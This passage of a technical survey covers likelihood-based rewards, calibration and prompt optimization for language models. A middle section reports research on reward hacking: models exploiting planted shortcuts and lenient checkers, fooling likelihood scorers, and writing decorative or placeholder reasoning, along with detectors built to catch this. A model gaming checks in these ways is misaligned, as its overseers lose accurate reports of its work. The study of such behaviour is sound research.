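| Average token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 / 3.0 | 57.4 / 47.3 / 2.0 | 30.8 / 21.7 / 3.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 / 2.3 |
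| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 / 2.2 | 56.8 / 44.2 / 1.6 | 32.4 / 18.0 / 2.3 | 37.9 / 25.8 / 1.8 |
| Average token log-probability | 43.7 / 34.8 / 2.3 | 56.1 / 42.5 / 1.6 | 32.2 / 18.3 / 2.3 | 38.1 / 25.8 / 2.0 |
| Supervised, no trace | 14.4 / 10.0 / 2.6 | 18.3 / 12.0 / 2.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 / 2.7 | 11.5 / 6.5 / 2.1 |

The rewards lead to similar accuracy when the models always choose the most likely token. When the models sample instead, the accuracy of the Qwen model trained on log-probability drops from 56.8% to 44.2% on MATH, while that of the one trained on correctness barely changes. The theory predicts this difference. On the ambiguous question, a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 is right 70% of the time if it always chooses the most likely token, because it always answers A. If it samples, it sometimes answers B, and its accuracy falls to 58%. The drop doesn't prove that the model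 is calibrated, though, because a needlessly unsure model would also lose accuracy when sampled.

On MATH, training on correctness makes Qwen more accurate than supervised fine-tuning does, but leaves it with higher perplexity. It solves 56% of the problems with a perplexity of 8.3 after training on correctness, compared with 18% and 2.0 after supervised fine-tuning. The more accurate model must therefore give some reference answers extremely low probabilities. On DeepScaleR, training on correctness raised Qwen's perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9 while nearly tripling its accuracy. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that models trained on log-probability avoid being confidently wrong because they leave some probability on every plausible answer.

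Part of the difference in perplexity comes from disagreement between traces. For Qwen on MATH, averaging over 32 traces improved the per-token log-probability from −1.77 to −1.03 under the probability reward, but only from −0.44 to −0.39 under the log-probability reward. JEPO fell in between, as the example of the committed traces would suggest. In the runs with four traces per question, its log-probability for Llama on MATH was −1.23 after one trace and −0.79 averaged over 32, compared with −0.83 and −0.72 for the plain log-probability reward. The models trained on log-probability were therefore less committed to an answer after any single trace, and still scored better after averaging.

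Perplexity on the reference answer is evidence about confident error, but it does not measure calibration. Two models can both have a perplexity of 2 and differ widely in calibration error. Suppose the first gives the right one-token answer a probability of 0.5 on every question and spreads the rest thinly over ten others. Its most likely answer is always right, but its confidence is only 50%, so its calibration error is 0.5. The second splits its probability equally between the right answer and one wrong one, and picks between them at random. It is right half the time at 50% confidence, so its calibration error is zero. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report no calibration error, so their results don't show how closely the models' confidence matches their accuracy.

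### Long answers and disappearing traces

On the long-answer datasets, the log-probability reward worked by nearly eliminating the reasoning. On proofs, Llama's reasoning traces shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting, and Qwen's from 226 to about 5. On Alpaca, they fell from 134 to 14 for Llama and from 84 to 17 for Qwen. The perplexities were almost the same as with supervised fine-tuning; for Llama on proofs, both methods gave 3.04. The probability reward left the traces on proofs at full length, but perplexity stayed at its starting value of 3.62 because the likelihood of a whole proof is too small to learn from.

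To find out why the traces shrank, Kwiatkowski and colleagues generated 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems before training. For a given problem, shorter traces tended to come with a higher log-probability for the reference answer, so reinforcement learning initially favored shorter traces. The traces also shrank at first on mathematics problems with short answers, but they later recovered, which did not happen with long answers. Penalizing short traces, or keeping the model closer to the original, preserved the reasoning but lowered the log-probability. Supervised training on answers that followed traces, before the reinforcement learning, kept the traces at roughly 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

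They offer two tentative explanations. Long traces may need more training before they help, since it is hard to tell which of hundreds of tokens contributed to the reward. Or the model may already do some reasoning in its layers while it writes a long answer. JEPO's earlier advantage over supervised fine-tuning on proofs appeared in runs about ten times as long. In these four runs, at least, the low perplexity on long answers is not evidence that the model learned to reason, because it had almost stopped writing any reasoning.

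### Measurements of calibration error

Ma and colleagues directly measured how training on correctness changes a model's confidence. The expected value of a correctness reward equals the probability reward when only one string counts as correct. Training Qwen3-8B with GRPO raised its average confidence on AIME 2024 from about 0.88 to above 0.98. To isolate overconfidence, they also measured expected calibration error over only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and it rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

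*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured token confidence, the average probability of the tokens in an answer, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on correctness. The expected calibration error was 0.36 on questions about a set of paragraphs and 0.26 on mathematics. Token confidence was far too high because the model usually settles on an answer in its trace, so the tokens are nearly certain by the time it writes the answer out. On the paragraph questions, token confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other measure tested.

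*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports the closest measurements for a logarithmic reward. Its model writes down a probability for an event that depends on chance. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so honest predictions should earn the most. Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with a minimal simulated model and 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own true rate. They then used results from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a cell.

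| Training algorithm | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

Like GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and RLOO compare each reward with a baseline, but they do not divide by the group's standard deviation. In the simulation, GRPO pushed predictions to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values allowed, depending on whether the true rate was below or above 50%. Accuracy hardly differed between algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

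Dividing by the group's standard deviation can encourage overconfidence. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a group of two outputs predicts 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to that outcome are −0.36 and −0.11, so 0.9 scores 0.13 above the group average. If it doesn't happen, the logarithms are −1.20 and −2.30, and 0.9 scores 0.55 below the average. Weighted by the true chances, the expected advantage of 0.9 is 0.7 × 0.13 − 0.3 × 0.55, or about −0.08, so training correctly discourages it. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the two differences into +1 and −1. The expected advantage becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training now encourages the overconfident prediction.

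Larger groups show the same bias, but it is milder. As predictions concentrate above one half, the scores vary more when the event does not happen, so dividing by their spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the reward. That makes the next round of predictions more extreme. Bereket and Leskovec's calculations show a similar bias with the Brier score. A proper scoring rule therefore does not guarantee accurate confidence if the training algorithm rescales the scores differently for each outcome. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used RLOO, which avoids this bias.

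These results are about stated probabilities, which the model learns only through the reward. When the reward is the log-probability of a reference answer, the supervised term also trains the answer's token probabilities directly, and GRPO's division affects only the term for the trace. The bias could still favor traces that lead to extreme probabilities, but its size may well differ.

### Scoring the confidence the model states

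Damani and colleagues keep the verifier and add a second score. In their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the model reasons, answers, analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that verdict. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

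p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right, and it then equals p². So whichever answer the model gives, it does best to report its honest confidence, and the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. On the ambiguous question, the expected reward is 0.49 for answering A with 70% confidence and 0.09 for answering B with 30% confidence.

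The logarithmic score is also proper, but it does not work when added to the correctness reward. A model that accurately reports its chance p of being right then earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. With a 60% chance of being right, it earns −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns almost 0. The model therefore earns more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues use the Brier score because it is bounded, so a large enough correctness reward can always outweigh it.

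*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bounded score is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping confidence accurate. The expected reward for an honest report has to rise with the chance of being right. One of the paper's rewards gives q, the reported confidence, for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This reward meets the condition even though it has no lower limit. Doubling the weight of the Brier term violates the condition, even though the term stays bounded.

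In their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did exploit these flaws. Training on either proper score alone reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets. The reward combining correctness with the logarithm was compared with training on correctness alone. On questions with some of the source paragraphs removed, it lowered accuracy from 63% to 20% on the easy ones and from 21% to 2% on the hard ones, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On BigMath, a dataset of mathematics problems, the same reward lowered accuracy by less than two points on easy problems and about five on hard ones. A logarithmic term with a smaller weight caused no such loss. The unbounded reward that passes the theoretical test still lowered accuracy by about 20 points on the easy problems of a harder mathematics set, so passing the test removes the incentive to fail but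 doesn't guarantee that training goes well.

RLCR's reward can also be read as an average payoff to users. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, imagine users who accept an answer only if its stated confidence reaches some threshold. Users set a higher threshold if a wrong answer would harm them more. Averaging the payoff over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives exactly RLCR's reward, the correctness reward minus the Brier score. When the researchers instead put a random threshold in the prompt and trained the model to answer or abstain accordingly, its behavior hardly changed with the threshold.

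RLCR greatly reduced calibration error in Damani and colleagues' tests. The questions that came with paragraphs were again missing some of the relevant ones. The results for new tasks are averages over datasets that were not used in training.

| Training data and method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, paragraph questions | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
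| Correctness only, paragraph questions | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR, paragraph questions | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| No training, mathematics | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Correctness only, mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| RLCR, mathematics | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

An error of 0.21 or 0.25 on new tasks is still large. On these tasks, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers also added up to more than 1. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's error on the paragraph questions was 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained only on correctness lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34. A second language model trained to judge the first one's answers did nearly as well on the familiar questions, with an error of 0.07, but this approach requires running both models.

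Researchers disagree about whether this calibration lowers accuracy. Damani and colleagues saw losses of less than one point. Ma and colleagues found a noticeable loss with Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, and argue that for an overconfident model, the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. Both can be right, because RLCR's proof describes the best possible model, and this conflict can keep training from reaching it. Ma and colleagues' alternative rewards the reasoning for correctness and the confidence statement for calibration, with each reward updating only its own part of the text. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it matched GRPO's accuracy and beat RLCR's by 4.3%.

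Stated confidence has another limitation that better rewards may not fix. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with RLCR or with Ma and colleagues' method mostly state the same few values, whether their answers are right or wrong. Fan, Gao and colleagues instead reserve two tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, and read the confidence from their relative probability. This confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly instead of through the reward for a sampled number. Although it is a token probability, training ties it to whether the answer is correct, not to how the answer is worded.

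### Training for several answers at once

Even a well-calibrated RLCR model gives only one answer to the ambiguous question. It can say that A is 70% likely without mentioning B. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train models to write a list of different answers after a single trace, with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list, minus the average squared difference between each confidence and the answer's score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A model that lists both A and B is sure to include the recorded answer, so it gains nothing by dropping B, and it earns the highest expected reward by giving A a confidence of 0.7 and B a confidence of 0.3. When only one answer can be right, a formatting rule also keeps the total confidence from exceeding 1.

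The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks and compared its lists of answers with sets of independent samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. In medical diagnosis, where several conditions may fit the symptoms, the lists contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, against 0.65 for the sets of samples, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, against 55% for a single answer from the ordinary model. On programming problems, both measures improved, and the accuracy of a single answer rose from 27% to 48%. On the paragraph questions, the gains were small.

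The model states its uncertainty in the text of these lists, and its token probabilities need not reflect it. For example, a model could accurately report 70% for A and 30% for B while writing the same list every time, with probabilities close to 1 for nearly every token, including the answer tokens.

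## When reasoning raises the reward without doing the work

VeriFree, RLPR and JEPO have the model write its reasoning trace from the question alone, unlike methods that show it the answer first. With the weights fixed, the trace depends only on the question and random sampling, so it can't contain anything about the reference answer that the model did not already know or work out. This suggests that if the answer becomes more likely after the trace, the model has made progress on the problem.

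The argument rules out copying from the prompt, but it is weaker when a question is repeated in training, because the trace may then reproduce an answer learned earlier. Even for a question used only once, the conclusion doesn't follow. Before reasoning, a model may give the reference answer a low probability because it hasn't done the calculation, because the probability is divided among a few options, or because the answer could be written as a fraction or a decimal. A trace that resolves any of these can raise that probability. The scorer may also respond to features of the trace unrelated to the problem.

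### Guessing among few options

Suppose a question has four options and the model has no idea which is right, so it gives each a probability of 0.25. It then writes a trace that argues for an option picked at random and ends up giving that option a probability of 0.99. One time in four the pick is right, and the reference answer's probability rises to 0.99. Training reinforces that trace, although its argument was worthless. Subtracting the score the answer gets without reasoning, as *RLPR* does, still leaves a gain of 0.74.

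The probability reward averages 0.25 over lucky and unlucky picks whether the model guesses boldly or stays undecided, so it doesn't discourage bold guessing. The log-probability reward discourages it because the average is −4.28 for the bold guess and −1.39 for staying undecided.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied guessing on AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, without planting any shortcut. When they rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose on the training questions but stagnated on the test questions. An intermediate checkpoint had a test accuracy of 45.6%, and further reinforcement learning lowered it to 44.3%. Fine-tuning the checkpoint instead on a random selection of its own correct answers raised test accuracy to 48.3%. Removing suspected guesses from the selection raised it to 53.5%, or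 about 12 more correct answers on the 230-question test than with the random selection.

Models also guess when there is no list of options. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked at how eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered hard mathematics and science problems, without planting shortcuts or training the models. They counted a correct answer as a shortcut if the model guessed, searched or checked a remembered answer instead of doing the step the problem was meant to test. A panel of language models flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Among answers marked correct on the harder problems, GPT-4.1 had the highest flagged share, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%. Compared with expert labels, the panel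 missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions, so the low rates are less reliable than the high ones.

Ren and colleagues then told three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to abstain. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of problems solved correctly without a flagged shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

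Some of these shortcuts are sound, though. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to it. A model took the sixth root and tried nearby primes until the product matched. A number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer even though the model skipped the intended derivation.

### Priming the form of the answer

A trace can make "8/5" more likely just by noting that the result should be a fraction in lowest terms. For long reference answers, the right vocabulary and tone may be enough. *NOVER* (2025) rewards traces for lowering the perplexity of the reference answer. In what looks like an extreme case, the reasoning in some of its runs shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the problem's academic discipline. A word like "thermodynamics" plausibly makes the terms in a thermodynamics answer more likely, although *NOVER*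 does not measure how much the keywords contributed.

Comparing the score with and without a trace doesn't expose priming, because a cue in the trace does raise the score. A better control is to attach the trace to a different question of the same kind, much as the work on story plans scored each plan against a random chapter from another book. If the trace raises the score there too, it was supplying style.

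A drop in perplexity can also count as evidence of cheating. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026), one model rewrites a question to make it clearer and another model solves it. The rewriter could work out the answer and include it in the new wording. To catch this, a third model measures the perplexity of the reference answer given only the question, before and after the rewrite, and the method penalizes the rewriter if perplexity drops by more than a set proportion. *NOVER* rewards lower perplexity as a sign of good reasoning, but a drop alone doesn't distinguish helpful reasoning from a leaked answer.

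### Deciding first and justifying afterwards

A model's answer may also be determined by the time it has read the question, so that it then writes a trace leading to that answer. Training can still raise the reward by teaching the model to answer better from the question alone, without the trace helping.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed two measures to detect this. To measure the causal importance of reasoning, they keep only the first k tokens of a trace, force the model to answer, and record the probability of the answer it gave after the full trace. They repeat this for every k and average the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each probability and the final one. The divergence is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the final probability is 0.95, the causal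 importance is about 0.34 when the probability was 0.10 for the first 80% of the trace and 0.95 from then on, and about 0.005 when it was 0.90 from the first token to the end.

The other measure is the sufficiency of reasoning. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace, then have GPT-4o-mini follow the remaining steps to an answer, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A vague trace tends to fail because GPT-4o-mini can't fill the gaps without the question.

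Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion were trained on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises with automatic checkers. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, the Llama model's final trace was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

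Yu and colleagues also trained the Qwen model to answer without a reasoning trace. On average, the version trained to reason was about 5 points less accurate than this one on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. This is good evidence that low scores on the two measures identify tasks where the reasoning contributed little.

The decline isn't inevitable. On eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. After reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4 with 64 traces and 0.05 without them, while sufficiency was 0.65 with the traces and less than 0.1 without them. On the hardest problems in MATH, ordinary training alone raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%.

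Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. One MATH problem asks for the area of the region between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, which is a square of area 4.5. In the example Yu and colleagues print, the trained model wrongly describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. A reader could still follow those steps to 4.5 without seeing the question, and the model may have depended on them.

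All these runs rewarded correct answers, not likelihood. The same weak incentive exists under a probability reward, because the expected correctness reward equals the probability reward for a short answer with one accepted wording. Both depend on the answer's probability at the end of the trace, not on when it rose. The task counts, however, do not transfer to likelihood training. The supervised term in methods such as VeriFree and JEPO gives the model another way to improve without using the trace, which could well make the problem worse. This applies especially to the log-probability reward, where the term has full weight and traces for long answers nearly disappeared. Yu and colleagues did not test this.

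### Exploiting the scorer

The scorer that computes the likelihood is also a neural network, and training can produce text that improves its score without better reasoning. In *NOVER*, Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters write eight reasoning traces per question. A scorer, which starts as a copy of the model, measures the perplexity of the reference answer after each trace. The reward depends on how the traces rank by perplexity, and on tasks with objective answers, only the trace with the lowest perplexity earns it.

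With just this reward and one for correct formatting, training failed in two ways. In some runs the outputs grew very long and garbled and lost the required format. In others the reasoning collapsed to the keywords described above. *NOVER* attributes both failures to a scorer that no longer matches the model it is scoring, and its ablation adds the remedies in stages:

| Reward and scorer | Effect on training |
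|---|---|
| Perplexity and format rewards, scorer never updated | Overlong garbled text or almost no reasoning |
| Scorer moved a tenth of the way toward the current model every 100 steps | Far fewer failures, but outputs still occasionally became overlong |
| Scorer not updated, but with an efficiency reward and no reward for badly formatted output | Training recovered from failures, but they kept returning |
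| All of these together | Stable for over 200,000 steps |

A trace's efficiency reward is the share of other traces in its group that are both longer and have higher perplexity. A short trace can't earn this reward if its perplexity is high.

The formula for perplexity may also have encouraged long outputs. *NOVER* divides the average log-probability of the reference tokens by 1 + ln n, where n is the number of tokens in the trace. If that average is −1, the perplexity is 1.20 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 1.13 after 1,000. Lower is better and only the ranking matters, so padding can make a trace rank above an equally useful shorter one. *NOVER* describes the division as a correction for length bias and does not test whether it encouraged long outputs.

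Updating the scorer removes the protection against memorization that Gurung and Lapata's frozen scorer provided. Still, the full method improved results on new questions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3% across seven datasets, compared with 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 31.1% before training.

Other scorers have similar problems. *NOVER* reports that when a language model served as a lenient judge, the trained model learned to offer rough ideas instead of precise answers. With a purpose-built verifier, the trained model sometimes wrote only the opening steps, and the verifier finished the calculation itself and approved the response. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the reward comes from a model that scores individual reasoning steps. Training a Qwen2.5 model on those scores alone eventually led it to write one step and stop.

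### Cutting the trace short

If a model uses a shortcut, its answer should be available early in its reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a detector called TRACE on this idea. They cut a reasoning trace at several points, force an answer at each, and plot the average reward against the share of the trace kept. The score is the area under this curve, which is high when a small part of the trace, such as the first tenth, already earns the reward. They flag a trace if it scores above the average for the model before training.

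The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves so that they would know which traces used them. In some mathematics runs, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem ID. In others, the checker accepted any negative number, and models learned to write plausible working and then add a minus sign. The programming runs either included a solution in the prompt or rewarded any program containing the keyword "else". For comparison, a larger language model checked the full trace for signs of cheating.

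Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, planted similar shortcuts and tracked several measures of confidence instead of the reward. One was the likelihood of the reference answer after each step. Another was the entropy of the next-token distribution where the answer begins, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few candidates. This entropy can be computed without a reference answer.

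The table measures detection with F1 and AUROC. F1 combines the share of flagged traces that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts flagged, and a perfect score is 1. AUROC is the chance that a random shortcut trace gets a higher score than a random non-shortcut trace, so guessing gives 0.5. Every row except AR-LSAT involves a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters.

| Task and shortcut | Planted? | Detection method | Result |
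|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer given as problem ID | Yes | TRACE | F1 near 1.0 |
| Same | Yes | Model reading the trace | F1 about 0.7 |
| Programming, solution in the prompt | Yes | TRACE | F1 about 0.6 |
| Same | Yes | Model reading the trace | F1 below 0.1 |
| Mathematics, answer given as problem ID | Yes | Early likelihood of the reference answer | AUROC 0.947 |
| Same | Yes | Early low entropy | AUROC 0.874 |
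| Mathematics, checker accepts multiples of 5 | Yes | Early likelihood of the reference answer | AUROC 0.100 |
| Same | Yes | Early low entropy | AUROC 0.904 |
| AR-LSAT, guessing | No | TRACE | F1 about 0.6 |
| Same | No | Gradient fingerprints | F1 about 0.8 |

An AUROC of 0.100 means the likelihood ranked the traces mostly backwards. A model that exploits the faulty checker reasons toward a multiple of 5, so the reference answer stays unlikely, while honest reasoning makes it more likely. This reversal matters less for models trained on likelihood, because any shortcut that earns them a high reward must make the reference answer likely.

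The gradient fingerprints in the last row come from Wang, Pham and colleagues. For each trace, they calculate how a small set of added weights would have to change to make the trace more likely. They sort these gradients into two clusters and have a language model inspect 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the shortcuts. The AR-LSAT labels are GPT-5's judgments of whether the reasoning was sound, so that comparison is less certain than the ones with planted shortcuts.

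A model may commit to an answer early without taking a shortcut, for example when it knows the answer to an easy question at once and keeps writing anyway. Wang, Joshi and colleagues warn that this would inflate their score, and they suggest measuring the inflation on questions known to be free of loopholes.

They also expect that penalizing early commitment in training would teach models to hide it, though they did not test this. Yu and colleagues ran a related experiment that added a reward for causal importance. Causal importance rose without lowering final accuracy. A rise in a rewarded measure is weak evidence on its own, but sufficiency, which was not rewarded, also rose. Rewarding sufficiency likewise raised causal importance.

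### Removing the hint

When the suspected shortcut is in the prompt, the most direct test is to remove it or replace it with a false hint. Wang, Joshi and colleagues use a false hint because it is stricter, since a model that copies will give the false answer and one that solves the problem should ignore it. In mathematics runs by Wang, Pham and colleagues, a model trained with leaked answers scored 67.9% with the leak present, but only 5.7% of its answers passed this test. A model trained on clean prompts reached 48.4%.

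This is stronger evidence than early commitment because it directly tests whether the answer depends on the hint. But the tester has to know what to remove. AR-LSAT has no hint, only a short list of options, and removing the list changes the task. Leaked answers are also a simple case. When Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced a hint such as "12" with an expression such as 3 × 3 + 3, models took longer to exploit it, and a model reading the traces caught them more often because the calculation tended to appear in the text.

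### Giving the trace to a different reader

A decorative trace is possible because the model still has the question in its context when it answers. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) have the model write a trace of limited length from the question, then predict the answer from the trace alone. The reward is the log-probability of the reference answer given the trace, minus the same quantity for a frozen copy of the model with its own trace. They call this Markovian training, after processes whose next step depends only on the current state. They compared it with an otherwise identical version that keeps the question in context. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

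| Dataset | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| SVAMP, arithmetic word problems | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy only slightly except on MMLU, so on most of these tasks the traces could contain nearly all the information needed to answer. Viteri and colleagues then damaged the traces by deleting tokens, changing characters or cutting off either end. The model that couldn't see the question lost more accuracy than the one that could, by 25 points on ARC-Challenge, 11 on SVAMP and about 5 on GSM8K. Part of that difference is expected, since the first model had only the trace to work from. But both models were trained on a log-probability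 reward, so the comparison shows that a model trained this way can rely on the question when its trace is damaged.

They also gave Llama's GSM8K traces to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and the much older and weaker GPT-2. As training progressed, the traces made the reference answer more likely for these models too. Llama is therefore unlikely to have hidden the answer in a private code, since GPT-2 could hardly decode one. The result is weaker evidence of how Llama found the answer. A trace that ends with the right number would help any model that can copy it, even if the number was a lucky guess. Deleting the answer from the trace first, as Yu and colleagues do, makes the test harder. Even then, as Viteri and colleagues acknowledge, the model could have worked out the answer while reading the question and written a correct derivation afterwards.

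## Searching for a context that makes the right answers likely

A model writes a new reasoning trace for every question. Context optimization instead looks for one context that helps with all the questions in a task, while the model's weights stay fixed. Given n training questions q₁, …, qₙ with reference answers a₁, …, aₙ, the likelihood version of the problem is to find the context c that maximizes

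log p(a₁ | c, q₁) + … + log p(aₙ | c, qₙ)

The context can contain instructions, worked examples, facts or strategies. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) gives a more general definition that allows any measure of error, so a search for the most accurate context also counts.

### The same loss as fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the same sum, but it holds the context fixed and varies the weights. Xia, Tang and Deng (2026), in *EMO*, express both methods with a single loss that depends on the weights and the context. Both methods score best on the training set when the model gives every recorded answer a probability of 1. Fine-tuning can get closer to this because the weights can store thousands of answers, while a short instruction has room for very few.

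A training program can move each weight slightly in the direction of the gradient, but a prompt can't be changed in such small steps, because there is no token halfway between "good" and "great". Trying every prompt is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ prompts of five tokens. Many models are also available only through an interface that gives no access to gradients. Researchers have dealt with these problems by using gradients only to suggest which tokens to try, by learning vectors that need not match any word, and by having a language model propose prompts.

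### Swapping one token at a time

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, searched for prompts for BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that fill in blanks. To classify a film review as positive or negative, they add a few "trigger" tokens and a blank after the review. The trigger tokens are the same for every review. The probability of the label "positive" is the sum of the probabilities of several words that could fill the blank, such as "marvelous", so the score doesn't depend on a single wording. The search then repeats these steps:

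1. Run a batch of training reviews through the model and compute the gradient of the correct labels' log-probability with respect to the embedding of one trigger token. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.
2. Multiply this gradient by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary (a dot product). The result estimates which replacements would raise the log-probability most.
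3. Try the 10 or 100 most promising tokens and measure the actual likelihood of the labels on another batch.
4. Keep the best token. After each round, measure the likelihood on held-out reviews, and at the end return the prompt that did best there.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The current token, with embedding (0.1, 0.3), scores 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01. A candidate at (1.0, 0.2) scores 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46, so the predicted gain in log-probability is 0.47. This prediction assumes the log-probability changes linearly, which is accurate only for small moves. Swapping tokens is a large move and may lower the likelihood, which is why step 3 includes a check.

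The best trigger for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which makes no sense as an instruction. With it, the model correctly classified 91.4% of test reviews, which were not used in the search. It reached 85.2% with a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 96.7%. For BERT, the search raised accuracy from 63.2% to 82.3%.

### Learning vectors instead of words

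CoOp, short for Context Optimization, comes from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*. It works with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP turns the image and each text into vectors and measures their cosine similarity s, which is higher the more closely the vectors point in the same direction. The probability of class k is

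p(k | image) = exp(100 sₖ) / [exp(100 s₁) + … + exp(100 s_K)]

where K is the number of classes.

CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with up to 16 learned vectors of 512 numbers each and leaves the class name in place. Since these vectors can take any value, ordinary gradient descent can train them. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct class, and the gradient passes through CLIP's text network, whose weights stay fixed. With 16 labeled images per class, the learned context beat handwritten prompts by about 15 percentage points on average across 11 datasets, and by more than 45 points on satellite images.

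The learned contexts are hard to interpret. Zhou, Yang and colleagues looked up the word closest to each vector and found a few relevant ones, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pets, but the words made little sense together. They add that the nearest word may not reflect what a vector does.

A context tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also helped with other kinds of pictures of the same objects. With four learned vectors and the strongest image network tested, accuracy rose from 46.2% to 47.9% on sketches and from 74.0% to 75.1% on paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The improvement on ImageNet itself was larger, from 66.7% to 71.7%. Some of the benefit therefore extends beyond the training photographs, at least for classes used in tuning.

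### Letting a language model propose prompts

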